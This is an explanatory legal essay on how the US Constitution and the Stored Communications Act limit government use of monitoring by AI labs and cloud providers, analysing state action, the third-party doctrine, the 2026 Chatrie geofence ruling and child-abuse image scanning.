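# Constitutional limits when governments rely on AI labs and cloud providers for monitoring

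## How the Constitution treats monitoring by private companies

The US Constitution limits governments but, with few exceptions, not private companies. The Fourth Amendment, its main protection for privacy, forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures" by officials. An official who wants to read someone's private papers usually has to persuade a judge first, but a company that holds the same papers on its servers can read them whenever its contract with the customer allows.

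Whether the Fourth Amendment protects a chatbot conversation can depend on whether the police or the company searches it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, describes a vandalism case in which police seized a suspect's phone. By their account, the suspect gave them the passcode and agreed to a search. They found that the suspect had asked OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, about the consequences of smashing windshields. Because officers searched the phone, the Fourth Amendment applied, and without the suspect's consent they would ordinarily have needed a warrant. If OpenAI's staff had instead read the same conversation on the company's servers, found it alarming and sent it to the police, no officer would have searched the phone, and the suspect would struggle to show that the Fourth Amendment applied.

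Chatbot histories are still new as evidence in court. Racovsky (2026), in *ChatGPT como testigo*, reports that the Washington Post counted at least 12 American cases in two years that used them.

### Three safety tools that companies operate

Many proposals for making AI safer depend on companies watching their customers. Three tools recur, and they collect very different things.

Compute monitoring means recording or reporting who uses large amounts of computing power, how much, and for what. Its safety purpose is to detect when someone is training a powerful model without regulators' knowledge. Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and developers who do not own such chips rent them from cloud providers. A provider's records show the customer's name, the payments, the number and type of chips, and the hours of use, but not necessarily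 what the customer computed.

Usage-policy enforcement goes further into the customer's affairs. A usage policy is a company's rules on what people may do with its AI models, and the company enforces it through refusals, account bans and reports to the authorities. To find violations, its software, and sometimes its staff, must examine conversations. This produces a file on a particular account that includes a judgment about the user, such as that they asked for help with a weapon or a fraud.

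Model-output logging means keeping the prompts that users send and the answers that models give. Investigators can reconstruct from the logs how someone used a model to write malware, and developers can check them for misbehaviour by the model. The logs also hold whatever else users typed, including questions about illness, marriage and legal trouble.

Companies run these tools because they own the chips and servers, see the activity first, employ people who understand it, and can cut off a customer at once. Monitoring is also legally easier for a company than for a government agency. A company may examine its customers' data under terms they accepted, without suspecting anyone in particular. An agency that read every user's conversations to find a few dangerous ones would be subject to the Fourth Amendment from the first conversation.

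Whether the Constitution limits a government that benefits from a private company's monitoring depends on whether the company's conduct counts as the government's own and whether obtaining the data is a search. A person can win on one of these questions and lose on the other.

### When a company's conduct counts as the government's

The leading case on private conduct is Burdeau v. McDowell (1921). Henry L. Doherty & Co. dismissed J. C. McDowell, an executive, for alleged fraud and took over his office in Pittsburgh. While private detectives had charge of the rooms, someone blew open two safes and forced open his desk, and the company shipped his papers to New York. Months later, it gave the Justice Department a letter from the desk. McDowell asked for his papers back before a grand jury could see them. The trial judge agreed, reasoning that the government should not use stolen property once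 the owner had demanded its return.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that order in *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921). It read the Fourth Amendment as restraining only the government. No federal official had taken part in the seizure or known of it when it happened, so prosecutors could keep the papers, and McDowell could seek redress from the people who had robbed him. The majority also pointed out that a prosecutor could have subpoenaed the papers once they were in someone else's hands. Justice Louis Brandeis, joined by Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, dissented, arguing that officials should follow the same rules of conduct as citizens and that respect for law would suffer if prosecutors knowingly benefited from a theft.

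The Fourth Amendment still does not restrict private companies, and some judges are uncomfortable with that. *Is Google a State Agent?* (Gray, 2024) begins with Justice Samuel Alito's lament that powerful companies now pose some of the greatest threats to individual privacy but are not bound by the amendment.

*Burdeau* depended on the government having no part in the search of the Pittsburgh office. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a search in which the government was involved from the start. Federal regulators had found that alcohol and drugs contributed to serious train accidents, so they required railroads to test the blood and urine of crews after certain accidents. They also allowed, but did not require, railroads to test employees who broke particular safety rules. The Court held that a railroad carrying out the compulsory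 tests acted as a government agent, meaning a private party whose search counts as the government's because the government compelled it, encouraged it or took part in it.

In Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied to the drug and alcohol tests that federal rules made optional for railroads, as well as to the required ones. The ruling on optional tests matters more for AI. Regulators had overridden state laws and union agreements that stood in the way of testing, forbidden railroads to bargain away the power to test, required them to take any employee who refused off duty, and given the agency a right to the samples and results. The Court found that these steps amounted to government encouragement, endorsement and participation. A law that "permitted" AI labs to scan conversations, overrode the privacy rules that forbade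 it and gave an agency a right to the findings would look much the same.

The Court still ruled against the railway workers. It found the tests reasonable without a warrant because rail safety was a need distinct from ordinary law enforcement, the rules left supervisors little discretion, and the employees worked in a heavily regulated industry. Defenders of mandatory compute monitoring could make a similar argument, but it would be weaker if the reports went straight to prosecutors.

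Lower courts have had to decide how the Fourth Amendment applies to searches that fall between government compulsion and purely private initiative. In *United States v. DiTomasso*, a federal trial court treated a search as subject to the Amendment when the private party would face liability for not carrying it out. Where no law compels the search, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, has considered whether the government knew of the intrusion or acquiesced in it, and whether the private party meant to help law enforcement or to serve its own purposes. An AI company nearly always has its own purposes, such as avoiding lawsuits and protecting its reputation, so this test favours the government.

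The Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, has held that the defendant bears the burden of proving that a private party's search was governmental action. That is hard for a defendant who never saw the emails between the company and the agency.

The same problem arises with constitutional rights outside the Fourth Amendment, where it is known as state action, meaning conduct attributable to the government. In the standard case, Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes, paid for the care of elderly and disabled patients in New York nursing homes. When private doctors and administrators decided that patients should move to cheaper facilities, the patients demanded the notice and hearing that the Constitution requires of a government. The state licensed the homes, subsidised them, prescribed their forms, could fine them, and paid the medical expenses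 of more than 90% of their patients.

In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held that New York was not responsible for nursing homes' decisions to transfer Medicaid patients to lower levels of care, even though the state funded and regulated the homes. A state normally answers for a private decision only when it has used coercive power or given "such significant encouragement, either overt or covert," that the law must treat the choice as the state's. Regulation alone does not meet that standard, and neither does approving of or acquiescing in a private party's choice. The majority saw the transfers as medical judgments by private people. In dissent, Justice William Brennan traced them to the state's wish to save money, which was the reason the cheaper levels of care existed.

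The *Blum* standard allows extensive cooperation between companies and the government, as a dispute over Twitter showed. Hannah Bloch-Wehba, a law professor writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a Ninth Circuit ruling that Twitter's enforcement of its content rules was not state action, even though the company had complied with 98% of California officials' requests, because Twitter had applied its own policy. Bloch-Wehba doubts that anyone can cleanly separate private decisions from public ones when companies and agencies work together every day. She also worries that if courts called such cooperation state action, companies might stop helping to avoid taking on constitutional duties. The First Amendment separately limits officials who use threats to suppress speech. For AI labs, the ruling suggests that courts are much less likely to treat a lab's enforcement as state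 action if the lab wrote the usage policy itself.

### When obtaining data is a search

Even when the government is undisputedly the one acting, the Fourth Amendment applies only if its conduct is a search or a seizure. Judges once looked mainly for physical trespass. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), FBI agents attached a listening device to the outside of a public telephone booth and recorded a man passing on gambling information. The U.S. Supreme Court found a search even though the agents had not entered the booth. *When Can the Government Get Your Data?* (Solove, 2026) sets out the two-part test that courts took from the case. The person must actually expect privacy, and society must be prepared to accept that expectation as reasonable. Government conduct is a search if it intrudes on a protected place or on a reasonable expectation of privacy.

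Two Supreme Court decisions from the 1970s create a problem for anyone who uses a cloud service, because they limit how much privacy people can reasonably expect for information they have given to a business.

In *United States v. Miller* (1976), federal agents suspected a Georgia man of dealing in untaxed whiskey. They subpoenaed his two banks, which gave them copies of his cheques, deposit slips and statements without telling him. The Court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in these records because he had given the information to the banks voluntarily, their employees saw it in the ordinary course of business, and he had taken the risk that they would pass it on. A federal law, the Bank Secrecy Act, required banks to keep such records, but the Court found that this did not change the result. This part of the ruling bears directly on any rule that would require cloud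 providers to keep records of their customers.

In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), a robbery victim in Baltimore received threatening calls from a man who said he was the robber. Without a warrant, police asked the telephone company to record the numbers a suspect dialled from home, and one of them was the victim's. The Court assumed that the company had acted as an agent of the police, since it installed the recording device at their request, but still ruled against the suspect. The majority reasoned that callers know they give the numbers to the telephone company, because it needs them to connect the calls and bill for them. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, arguing that people do not freely accept the risk of disclosure when the alternative is to give up the telephone.

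These cases established the third-party doctrine, the rule that a person generally keeps no Fourth Amendment protection in information voluntarily given to someone else. How far it applies to chatbots would depend partly on the companies' terms and practices. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that its terms expressly tell users it may disclose their prompts to third parties. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* covers plaintiffs who allege that outside contractors read conversations on a large scale. A prosecutor could use either point to argue that a chat log is like a cheque that a bank clerk sees.

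That comparison is weaker than it was. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the doctrine to location records held by a phone company, and in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) it refused again for records held by Google. The Court has not overruled *Miller* or *Smith*, but Solove thinks many older rulings are now either invalid or confined to their facts. Compute records remain close to the facts of *Miller* because they are a business's own account of who bought what and how they paid.

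### What police may do with a company's findings

When a company monitoring its users finds something and hands it to an officer, the legal question is whether the officer conducts a separate search by examining it.

In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a federal drug agent did not need a warrant to look at the contents of a parcel that a private company's employees had already examined. Federal Express employees had opened the damaged parcel to inspect it for an insurance claim. They cut open a tube inside, found plastic bags of white powder, put the bags back and called federal drug agents. Without a warrant, an agent took the bags out again and tested a trace of the powder, which was cocaine. The Court reasoned that the agent learned nothing significant by looking that he had not already learned from the employees. It also held that the chemical test was not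 a search, because it could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine, and nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in possessing cocaine.

Under the private search doctrine, the government may repeat a search that a private party has already made, but may not go beyond it without a warrant. *The Private Search Doctrine After Jones* (MacKie-Mason 2017) traces the doctrine to *Katz*. The reasoning is that the Fourth Amendment protects expectations of privacy, so an officer who repeats a private search intrudes on nothing because the first search has already destroyed the expectation. Justice Byron White agreed with the result in *Jacobsen* but not with this reasoning. He pointed out that it would let police follow a burglar into a locked house, so long as the burglar had reported what he saw. Some lower courts share his worry. The Sixth Circuit, for example, declined to extend the doctrine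 to a motel room that the manager had entered first.

The more of its users' data a company reads, the more the police may see without a warrant. If a lab's reviewer read one conversation and reported it, an officer may generally read that conversation. But Wallentine, in *Is Non-Governmental AI Searching a Private Search?*, tells police officers that opening additional files or exploring a whole account could raise different constitutional issues.

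### Subpoenas, court orders and warrants

When a company does not volunteer data, the government must demand it with one of three tools, each harder to obtain than the last: a subpoena, a court order or a warrant. A subpoena is a written demand for documents or testimony that a prosecutor or an agency can usually issue without asking a judge, although the recipient can challenge it in court. The kind of court order at issue here requires a judge to find that specific facts make the records relevant to an investigation. A warrant requires a judge to find probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime, and it must describe specifically what officers may search and take.

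The Stored Communications Act (SCA) of 1986 governs when providers may or must disclose users' stored communications and records. Congress passed it because lawmakers feared that the Constitution would not protect this data. A Senate report of the time, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, warned that data under the control of an outside computer operator "may be subject to no constitutional privacy protection". The Act distinguishes the content of a communication from non-content records about it, such as the account name, the time, the payment or the amount of use. The type of data determines how strong a legal demand the government needs to obtain it.

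| Demand | Who approves it | What the government must show | What it obtains under the SCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Usually no judge beforehand | Relevance to an investigation | Basic subscriber records: name, address, session times, type of service, means of payment |
| Court order | A judge | Specific facts giving reasonable grounds to think the records relevant and material to a criminal investigation | Other non-content records, such as detailed logs of account activity |
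| Warrant | A judge | Probable cause, and a particular description of what to search and seize | Content, such as the text of messages |

The last row is closer to practice than to the statute, whose 1986 text allows the government to obtain some older content with only a subpoena or a court order if it notifies the user. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit held that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for the content of emails, and large providers have since insisted on one.

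The SCA also bars providers that serve the public from volunteering content to the government, with exceptions such as emergencies and user consent. This protects users where the Constitution, under *Burdeau*, does not. An AI service's conversation logs get the strongest protection in the table if the SCA covers the service, but much of what compute monitoring collects gets the weakest.

Congress can strengthen or weaken statutory protections. It gave bank customers some protection by law two years after *Miller*, and it could give AI users more than they have now. It could also lower the SCA's requirements, or add exceptions to them, as far as the Fourth Amendment allows. The Fourth Amendment sets no minimum for data within the third-party doctrine.

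### Winning the point and losing the case

Most of this law comes from cases in which criminal defendants asked judges to suppress evidence, or keep it out of the trial. Suppression is the usual remedy for an unconstitutional search and is meant to deter the police from conducting another.

The exclusionary rule is meant to deter police misconduct, so courts make an exception for officers who act in good faith. In *United States v. Leon* (1984), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors may use evidence from a defective warrant if officers reasonably relied on it. Later decisions extended the exception to officers who rely on a statute or binding court ruling that turns out to be wrong. The exception matters most when technology is new, because officers can usually point to some existing law they relied on when a defendant first challenges a method. *Warshak* established the warrant rule for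 email, but the defendant's conviction stood because the agents had relied on the SCA. Timothy Carpenter won in the Supreme Court but then lost in the lower court for the same reason. The trial judge in *Chatrie* found that the warrant "plainly violates" the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception.

Violating the SCA has even less effect on a trial. The Act provides for civil suits and for discipline of officials, but a violation of the statute alone does not lead to suppression of evidence. Suppression also helps only people whom the government prosecutes. Someone whose conversations an agency read but never used in a prosecution would have to sue, and could do so only after learning that the agency had read them.

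## Chatrie v. United States: location records held by Google

In *Chatrie v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court held on 29 June 2026 that police conduct a search when they obtain a phone user's location records from Google, even if the records cover only two hours. The police had a warrant, so the ruling did not settle whether they acted lawfully. The ruling matters for other data because lower courts must now compare the majority's reasons for refusing to apply the third-party doctrine with the facts of each new kind of company record.

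### The robbery and the warrant

At about 4:50 p.m. on 20 May 2019, a man gave a note demanding $100,000 to a teller at a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. When she said she could not get that much, he drew a gun, ordered everyone to the floor and made the manager open a safe. He left on foot with $195,000. Police learned from witnesses and camera footage that he had come from the corner of a church next door and had seemed to be talking on a mobile phone, but they could find out nothing more.

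On 14 June, police applied for a geofence warrant from a Virginia magistrate, a judicial officer who can issue warrants. Police use a geofence warrant to order a company to hand over data about the phones that were within a set boundary around a crime scene at the time of the crime, without naming a suspect. It is a type of reverse search, in which investigators start from a place, phrase or prompt and ask a company which users match it. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to figures the U.S. Supreme Court cited.

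The Midlothian warrant followed a standard procedure that Google had worked out with law enforcement officials. Google first gave the police anonymous location data for the 19 users who were within 150 metres of the credit union between 4:20 and 5:20 p.m. Officers picked nine of them, and Google supplied their movements from 3:50 to 5:50 p.m., wherever they had gone. Officers then picked three, and Google identified them by name. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery and moved towards a residential district straight after it.

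Under the warrant, officers were only to "attempt to narrow down the list" by comparing the data with what they knew of the crime. The magistrate set no limit on how many people they could seek more data about. They first asked for the wider movements and account details of all 19 people, and shortened the list only because Google insisted.

The data came from Location History, an opt-in service that more than 500 million people worldwide had turned on. It recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, whether or not the owner was using the phone, and kept running even if the owner deleted the app they had used to turn it on. Google stored the records on its own servers until July 2025, when it moved them to users' devices. Google says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for Location History. Its change had therefore largely ended the practice a year before the Court ruled on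 it. Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber have also received geofence warrants, but only Google is known to have answered them.

### Three rulings against Chatrie

A federal grand jury charged Chatrie with robbery and firearms offences, and he asked the trial court to suppress the Google data. In 2022 the judge found the warrant defective but refused to suppress the data because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith.

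Chatrie appealed to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia. In 2024 a divided panel ruled against him on a different ground, holding that there was no search because he had voluntarily exposed two hours of data to Google. The full court reheard the case and affirmed his conviction in April 2025 in a one-sentence opinion. NACDL, the national association of criminal defence lawyers, counted nine separate opinions attached to it, spanning 126 pages. The judges split seven to seven on whether there was a search. Most of the seven who found one thought the warrant invalid, but most of them would still have admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception.

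The Supreme Court agreed to decide only whether the police had violated the Fourth Amendment, and declined to review good faith.

### What Carpenter had left open

Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion starts from *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). In that case, police investigating a string of Radio Shack robberies already suspected Timothy Carpenter. Without a warrant, they obtained his phone companies' records of the cell sites his phone had connected to, and those records placed him near the robberies.

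The Court refused to treat those records like the cheques in *Miller* or the dialled numbers in *Smith*. Location records reveal much more, because people carry their phones into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters. Phone companies keep these records on everyone, so police can trace the past movements of someone nobody had reason to follow at the time. The Court also reasoned that customers do not "share" this information in the ordinary sense, because a phone produces it just by being in use and people can hardly take part in modern life without one.

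*Carpenter* was deliberately narrow. The Court held that obtaining seven days of records was a search, but did not decide whether obtaining records for a shorter period would be. In a passage Solove reproduces, it also declined to address real-time tracking, security cameras, business records that happen to reveal a location, collection for foreign affairs or national security, and "tower dumps", which are records of every device that connected to a particular cell site during a particular period. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) describes the central issue in *Chatrie* as whether the rule for days or months of phone-company records also covered a few hours of records from a technology company.

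Kagan found Google's records at least as intrusive as the phone company records in Carpenter v. United States on every measure that the Court had considered important in that 2018 case. Phone companies had placed Carpenter within an area of one-eighth to four square miles, on average 101 times a day. Google placed Chatrie within about 20 metres, and Location History typically took 720 readings a day. It could also estimate which floor of a building a phone was on.

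Kagan also noted that Google's users consulted Location History as a journal of their travels and could edit it. This consideration had not helped Carpenter, because most people do not know that cell-site records exist. She compared Location History to emails, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even though Google stores them. Emails were not at issue, so the comparison does not bind lower courts, but it gives some Supreme Court support to the warrant rule for email, which had rested on lower-court decisions such as *Warshak*.

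### Why two hours of data were enough

The government mainly argued that two hours of movements reveal little about anyone. It said a single stop at a doctor's office does not show why the person went. Kagan answered that one visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a criminal defence lawyer can be what a person wants to keep private. Police who can choose the place as well as the time could also list everyone at a gun show or a political rally. In Chatrie's case, the two-hour records showed people travelling to and from homes, a school and a hospital.

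She also rejected the idea that a search begins only after officers have learned a certain amount. An officer who opens a front door slightly and sees only a rug has still searched the house, and the FBI's recordings in *Katz* were a search even though they lasted only 18 minutes. At oral argument, the government's lawyer accepted that using two hours of location data to follow someone into a home would "probably" be a search, but said that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan replied that officers cannot know beforehand what the data will show, so whether they have conducted a search cannot depend on it.

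Her argument about databases could extend furthest beyond location. The police chose two hours, after the event, from a record of all Chatrie's movements, rather than following him for two hours. She wrote that being able to choose which hours to examine is more a convenience for the government than a limit on its power. The same reasoning would apply to any complete log from which investigators request a small part, although the Court applied it only to location.

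The government relied on *United States v. Knotts* (1983), in which the Court found no search when police used a radio beeper to help follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. Kagan confined that case to rudimentary equipment and public roads. She also doubted that a time limit could work, because if six hours were free of constitutional control, police might request records from 6 a.m. to noon and then from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.

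The law professor Orin Kerr (2026) supported the government in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, but urged the Court not to decide the case on the basis of the short period. He argued instead that Chatrie had no protection under *Carpenter* because he had chosen to turn on Location History.

### Why turning the service on did not give up privacy

The argument from choice is serious because Carpenter could have avoided creating cell-site records only by giving up his phone, whereas Chatrie could have kept his phone and left Location History off. By the government's count, roughly two-thirds of Google's account holders left it off.

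Kagan first disputed how freely users had chosen to turn on the service. Google asked them to do so when they opened an account and when they set up an Android phone or certain apps. It warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without the service. Google did not say in the prompt how often or how precisely it would record their location, or that the police might obtain the records.

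She then asked how many people would have to use a service before it counted as unavoidable. The government suggested that the case would be much closer if 80% of active account holders had turned on Location History. Under that approach, people could lose constitutional protection when an app became less popular, and neither users nor police could tell in advance whether a service was protected.

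Kagan's broadest answer was that almost everything people do on a smartphone requires choosing to use a service. Sending an email, uploading a photograph and adding a calendar entry all place private material on a company's servers. If that choice gave up Fourth Amendment protection, very little on a phone would keep it. She concluded that people do not share private information, in the sense that matters, "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do."

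The ruling weakens any argument that rests on a company's terms of service. Google advised users that it could share their information with law enforcement, as the dissent stressed, but the majority still found that Chatrie had a reasonable expectation of privacy.

### How the justices divided

Six justices agreed on the result, but only five of them adopted the reasoning above. The three dissenters did not all object to the same thing.

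| Opinion | Justices | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Kagan, Roberts, Sotomayor, Kavanaugh, Jackson | A search, because Chatrie had a reasonable expectation of privacy |
| Concurrence | Jackson, Sotomayor | The warrant was also invalid, at least where officers chose whose wider movements and names to obtain |
| Concurrence in the judgment only | Gorsuch | A search, because the records were Chatrie's property |
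| Dissent, on whether to decide the case | Alito, Thomas | The Court should have dismissed the case or affirmed on good faith |
| Dissent, on *Miller* and *Carpenter* | Alito, Barrett | No search |
| Dissent, on older history and the effects of the ruling | Alito alone | No search under the original understanding, and no workable limit to the new rule |

Justice Clarence Thomas therefore took no position on whether there had been a search in this case. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately to say that she did not object to *Carpenter* or to the decision to hear the appeal.

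Justice Neil Gorsuch would abandon both the *Katz* test and the third-party doctrine. He asked whether the records were Chatrie's "papers" or "effects" under the Fourth Amendment, and concluded that they were his effects. In its agreement, Google called them "your" information, and Chatrie could edit, export or delete them. Virginia law also treats computer data as property. Gorsuch argued that people still own property they leave with someone else, as when they hand their car keys to a valet. On this view, a company's contract could strengthen a user's claim, since terms that let users delete their data and promise to keep others out suggest ownership.

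Gorsuch also concluded that the search began before any officer saw the data. Citing *Skinner*, he reasoned that the government conducts a search when it enlists a private party to search for it, and the police had compelled Google to go through Chatrie's records. The majority did not need this argument, but it would matter in any case where a company must examine many users' data and gives the government only a few results.

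### The case against the ruling

Justice Samuel Alito thought *Miller* decided the case. He stressed that the bank in *Miller* had been a party to its customer's transactions and kept records of them for its own business. He argued that Google was in the same position because it offered Chatrie a service, used his location for purposes such as targeted advertising, and told users that it might share information with the police. In his view, Chatrie, like the bank's customer, had taken the risk that the company would share his information with the government.

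Alito and Barrett gave three reasons why the exception made in *Carpenter* did not apply. First, the police obtained two hours of data, whereas one company in *Carpenter* had handed over 127 days. Second, the police centred the boundary on a credit union, a public place, so any data from inside a private home was incidental, and a court could suppress that part alone. Third, phones work without Location History, and millions of people never turned it on. The Court had protected Carpenter because of the length and completeness of the records and his lack of choice. All three factors were weaker in *Chatrie*, so by their reasoning the case should have come out the other way.

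Writing for himself, Alito then asked why the Constitution should protect a phone's location but not a bank statement. Cards are also close to indispensable, and a modern statement can show a person's donations, medical visits and which bars they visit. He asked the same about Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments. He believed that the third-party doctrine still covered such records, but that the majority had given courts no way to tell whether it did. Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, also pressed the comparison with bank records. The majority relied on the Court's 2018 view that location records differ in kind from bank records. That distinction is convincing for the cheques and deposit slips of the 1970s, but much less so for a card statement that lists every shop and clinic a person has paid.

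Alito, joined by Thomas, also objected that the ruling could not help Chatrie. His appeal depended on suppressing the evidence, but a majority of the Fourth Circuit had already found good faith, and Kagan's opinion did not disturb that finding. Google had meanwhile made the procedure obsolete. Alito called the result an advisory opinion, one that does not affect the parties before the court. Kagan replied that the Fourth Circuit could reconsider good faith, and that *Leon* itself allows courts to decide the Fourth Amendment question first in order to guide the police.

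### What the Court did not decide

A search under a valid warrant is normally lawful. The majority did not decide whether this warrant was valid, and returned the case to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether each stage had probable cause and a sufficiently specific description. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held that the later stages failed because officers could obtain more data without persuading a magistrate that they had grounds to obtain it.

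The Court also did not decide whether reverse searches are valid in general. NACDL's Fourth Amendment Center argues that geofence warrants name no suspect and search the data of millions of people without cause, which makes them general warrants, the open-ended kind that the Fourth Amendment forbids. Kerr argues that a geofence warrant can be valid if it is narrow enough in time and area. He thinks the initial request for phones near the credit union met that standard, but that the legality of the next stage was unclear.

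The majority also did not decide whether the good-faith exception applied, and it said its decision did not cast doubt on warrantless geofence searches in emergencies. Its formal holding covers only historical phone location data.

The Fourth Circuit had not ruled on the remanded case by late October 2026. Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants* reports that a former federal magistrate judge and a group of law professors asked the court to find the warrant too broad. Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (20 October 2026) reports that the court had scheduled argument.

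In August 2026, a federal judge in Mississippi applied *Chatrie* to tower dumps, a method that *Carpenter* had left open. The FBI had sought four warrants for tower dumps to identify who had committed a series of crimes. A magistrate judge refused all four in 2025, saying the FBI was asking for "an entire haystack because it may contain a needle." Techdirt's *3rd party doctrine*, a collection of posts on the subject, reports that the August ruling upheld the refusal. The government argued that tower dumps do not track people as the records in *Carpenter* did. The reviewing judge accepted that tower dumps are less detailed than geofence data but still found them a serious intrusion, citing *Chatrie* to say that the length of a search does not determine whether one occurred.

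The ruling applies *Chatrie* beyond Google's records, but only to another form of phone location data. In refusing the warrants, the court also relied heavily on a 2024 Fifth Circuit decision that had declared geofence warrants unconstitutional. Courts in other circuits are not bound by that decision and could agree that a tower dump is a search but still approve a warrant for one.

### Carrying the reasoning to other records

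*Miller* and *Smith* still apply to the kinds of records they concerned, but the government can no longer win simply by showing that a company held the data and that the user had agreed to its collection. Solove finds three considerations in *Chatrie*: what type of data the government gathers, how it gathers the data, and how much it gathers. He thinks any one of them can be enough for Fourth Amendment protection. That is a generous reading, since Kagan found the records both highly revealing and not truly shared, and did not say whether either finding alone would be enough.

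A more cautious court would probably begin with how much the records reveal about a person's private life, including what investigators could learn if they were free to pick any records from the whole database. It would then ask how far people can live an ordinary life without creating the records. After *Chatrie*, the fact that users can turn the recording off does not settle that question. The court could also consider whether the records are the user's own, like a diary or an email, or the company's account of its dealings with a customer.

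How the government got the data matters too. In *Chatrie*, police compelled Google to produce it, and Kagan described the intrusion as occurring when police "demand the information". If Google had found the records suspicious and volunteered them, the government would have invoked *Burdeau*. Whether an agency may buy data after *Chatrie* is even less certain, and Solove's answer is "maybe".

Suppose investigators demand a cloud customer's billing totals for April. The invoices show the customer's name, the amount due and the card used. The provider produced these figures to charge for its service, and they do not show where the customer went, whom they met or what they wrote. The customer may have had no practical alternative to renting computers, but the records reveal so little that a court would very probably follow *Miller* and require no warrant.

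Suppose the investigators demand the precise locations of the same customer's phone for the same month. At 720 readings a day, they would receive about 21,600 points, each accurate to within about 20 metres. The points would show where the customer slept, worshipped and saw a doctor. If the investigators also obtained other people's records, they could see who was probably with the customer. Obtaining the customer's records is a search under *Carpenter* because they cover more than a week. Under *Chatrie*, obtaining records for even a single afternoon would be a search. The investigators would need a warrant except in an emergency.

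Both demands compel a company to produce a month of records it holds, so neither the period nor the company's possession of the data explains the different results. Chat logs are more like the location records because they can reveal so much. Records of computing use become less like the invoices as providers add detail about what each customer ran.

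## Scanning of cloud files for child abuse images

In *Chatrie*, police ordered Google to search its location records. Large online services scan their users' files for images of child sexual abuse without any official order. Federal law requires them to report what they find, and police use the reports to obtain search warrants. This is the longest-running American system in which companies search, a statute requires them to report, and police act on the reports. Almost all courts agree that the scanning is private conduct, but they disagree about whether an officer needs a warrant to open a file that no company employee has viewed.

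### From upload to search warrant

On 13 January 2023, Michael Gasper of Waukesha County, Wisconsin, uploaded a 16-second video to his account with Snapchat, a messaging service. Snapchat checks uploads with PhotoDNA, a Microsoft program that compares files with known child abuse material. The program flagged the video, and Snapchat sent it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that runs the national CyberTipline for such reports. Nobody at Snapchat had watched the video. NCMEC's staff did not watch it either, but matched it to visually similar files that NCMEC had already viewed and classified. Because the internet address in the report pointed to Wisconsin, NCMEC passed the report and the video to that state's Department of Justice.

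An analyst there opened the video without a warrant. The department then sent Gasper's internet provider an administrative subpoena and received his name and address. A county detective also watched the video without a warrant and relied on it when he applied to search Gasper's home and devices. A judge issued the warrant on 20 March. Officers found ten illegal files on Gasper's phone, and he admitted keeping them there, according to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Michael Joseph Gasper* (2026).

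Hash matching compares a file's hash value, a short string of characters computed from its contents, with the hash values of known illegal files. In *Brief in Opposition*, Wisconsin's lawyers Kaul, Conway and Blimling liken the hash value to a vehicle identification number because it stays the same when someone renames the file. Altering a single pixel substantially changes an ordinary hash value, so a user could defeat the check with a trivial edit. PhotoDNA makes this harder by hashing pieces of a file and measuring how similar they are to pieces of known files. A PhotoDNA match therefore shows that two files are very similar, but not necessarily identical.

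NCMEC received more than 36 million reports in 2023, so having employees look at every flagged file would be a large and distressing job. Some companies have employees look at some of the files. In 2021, Google's scan flagged four files in the photo account of another Wisconsin man, Andreas Rauch Sharak, and an employee viewed each one before Google reported him.

### A duty to report but not to search

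Section 2258A of title 18 of the United States Code, which dates from 2008, requires a provider with "actual knowledge" of apparent child abuse material on its service to report it to NCMEC, which must forward the report to law enforcement. The D.C. Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court in Washington, wrote that once Google discovers such material, "it may not keep that information to itself." A large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence. The SCA's ban on volunteering users' content has an exception for reports to NCMEC.

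Section 2258A also provides that it does not require a company to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for the material. A company must report any image it finds when it looks, but it does not violate the section by never looking, however many illegal images its users store.

Courts give this difference great weight because a private party becomes a government agent when the government compels it to search, as *Skinner* established for railway drug tests. If Congress ordered providers to scan, every scan would arguably be a warrantless government search of a user nobody suspected. Defendants could then ask judges to suppress both the flagged files and any evidence police found by following them up. The argument that justified the railway tests would be little help, because the reports go to police. Congress may therefore obtain more usable evidence by letting companies decide whether to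 scan than by requiring them to.

### Why courts treat the scan as private

Wisconsin charged Rauch Sharak with 15 counts of possessing child pornography, and he pleaded guilty after the trial court refused to suppress the evidence. He argued that federal law had made Google a government agent, but in February 2026 the Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously upheld his conviction.

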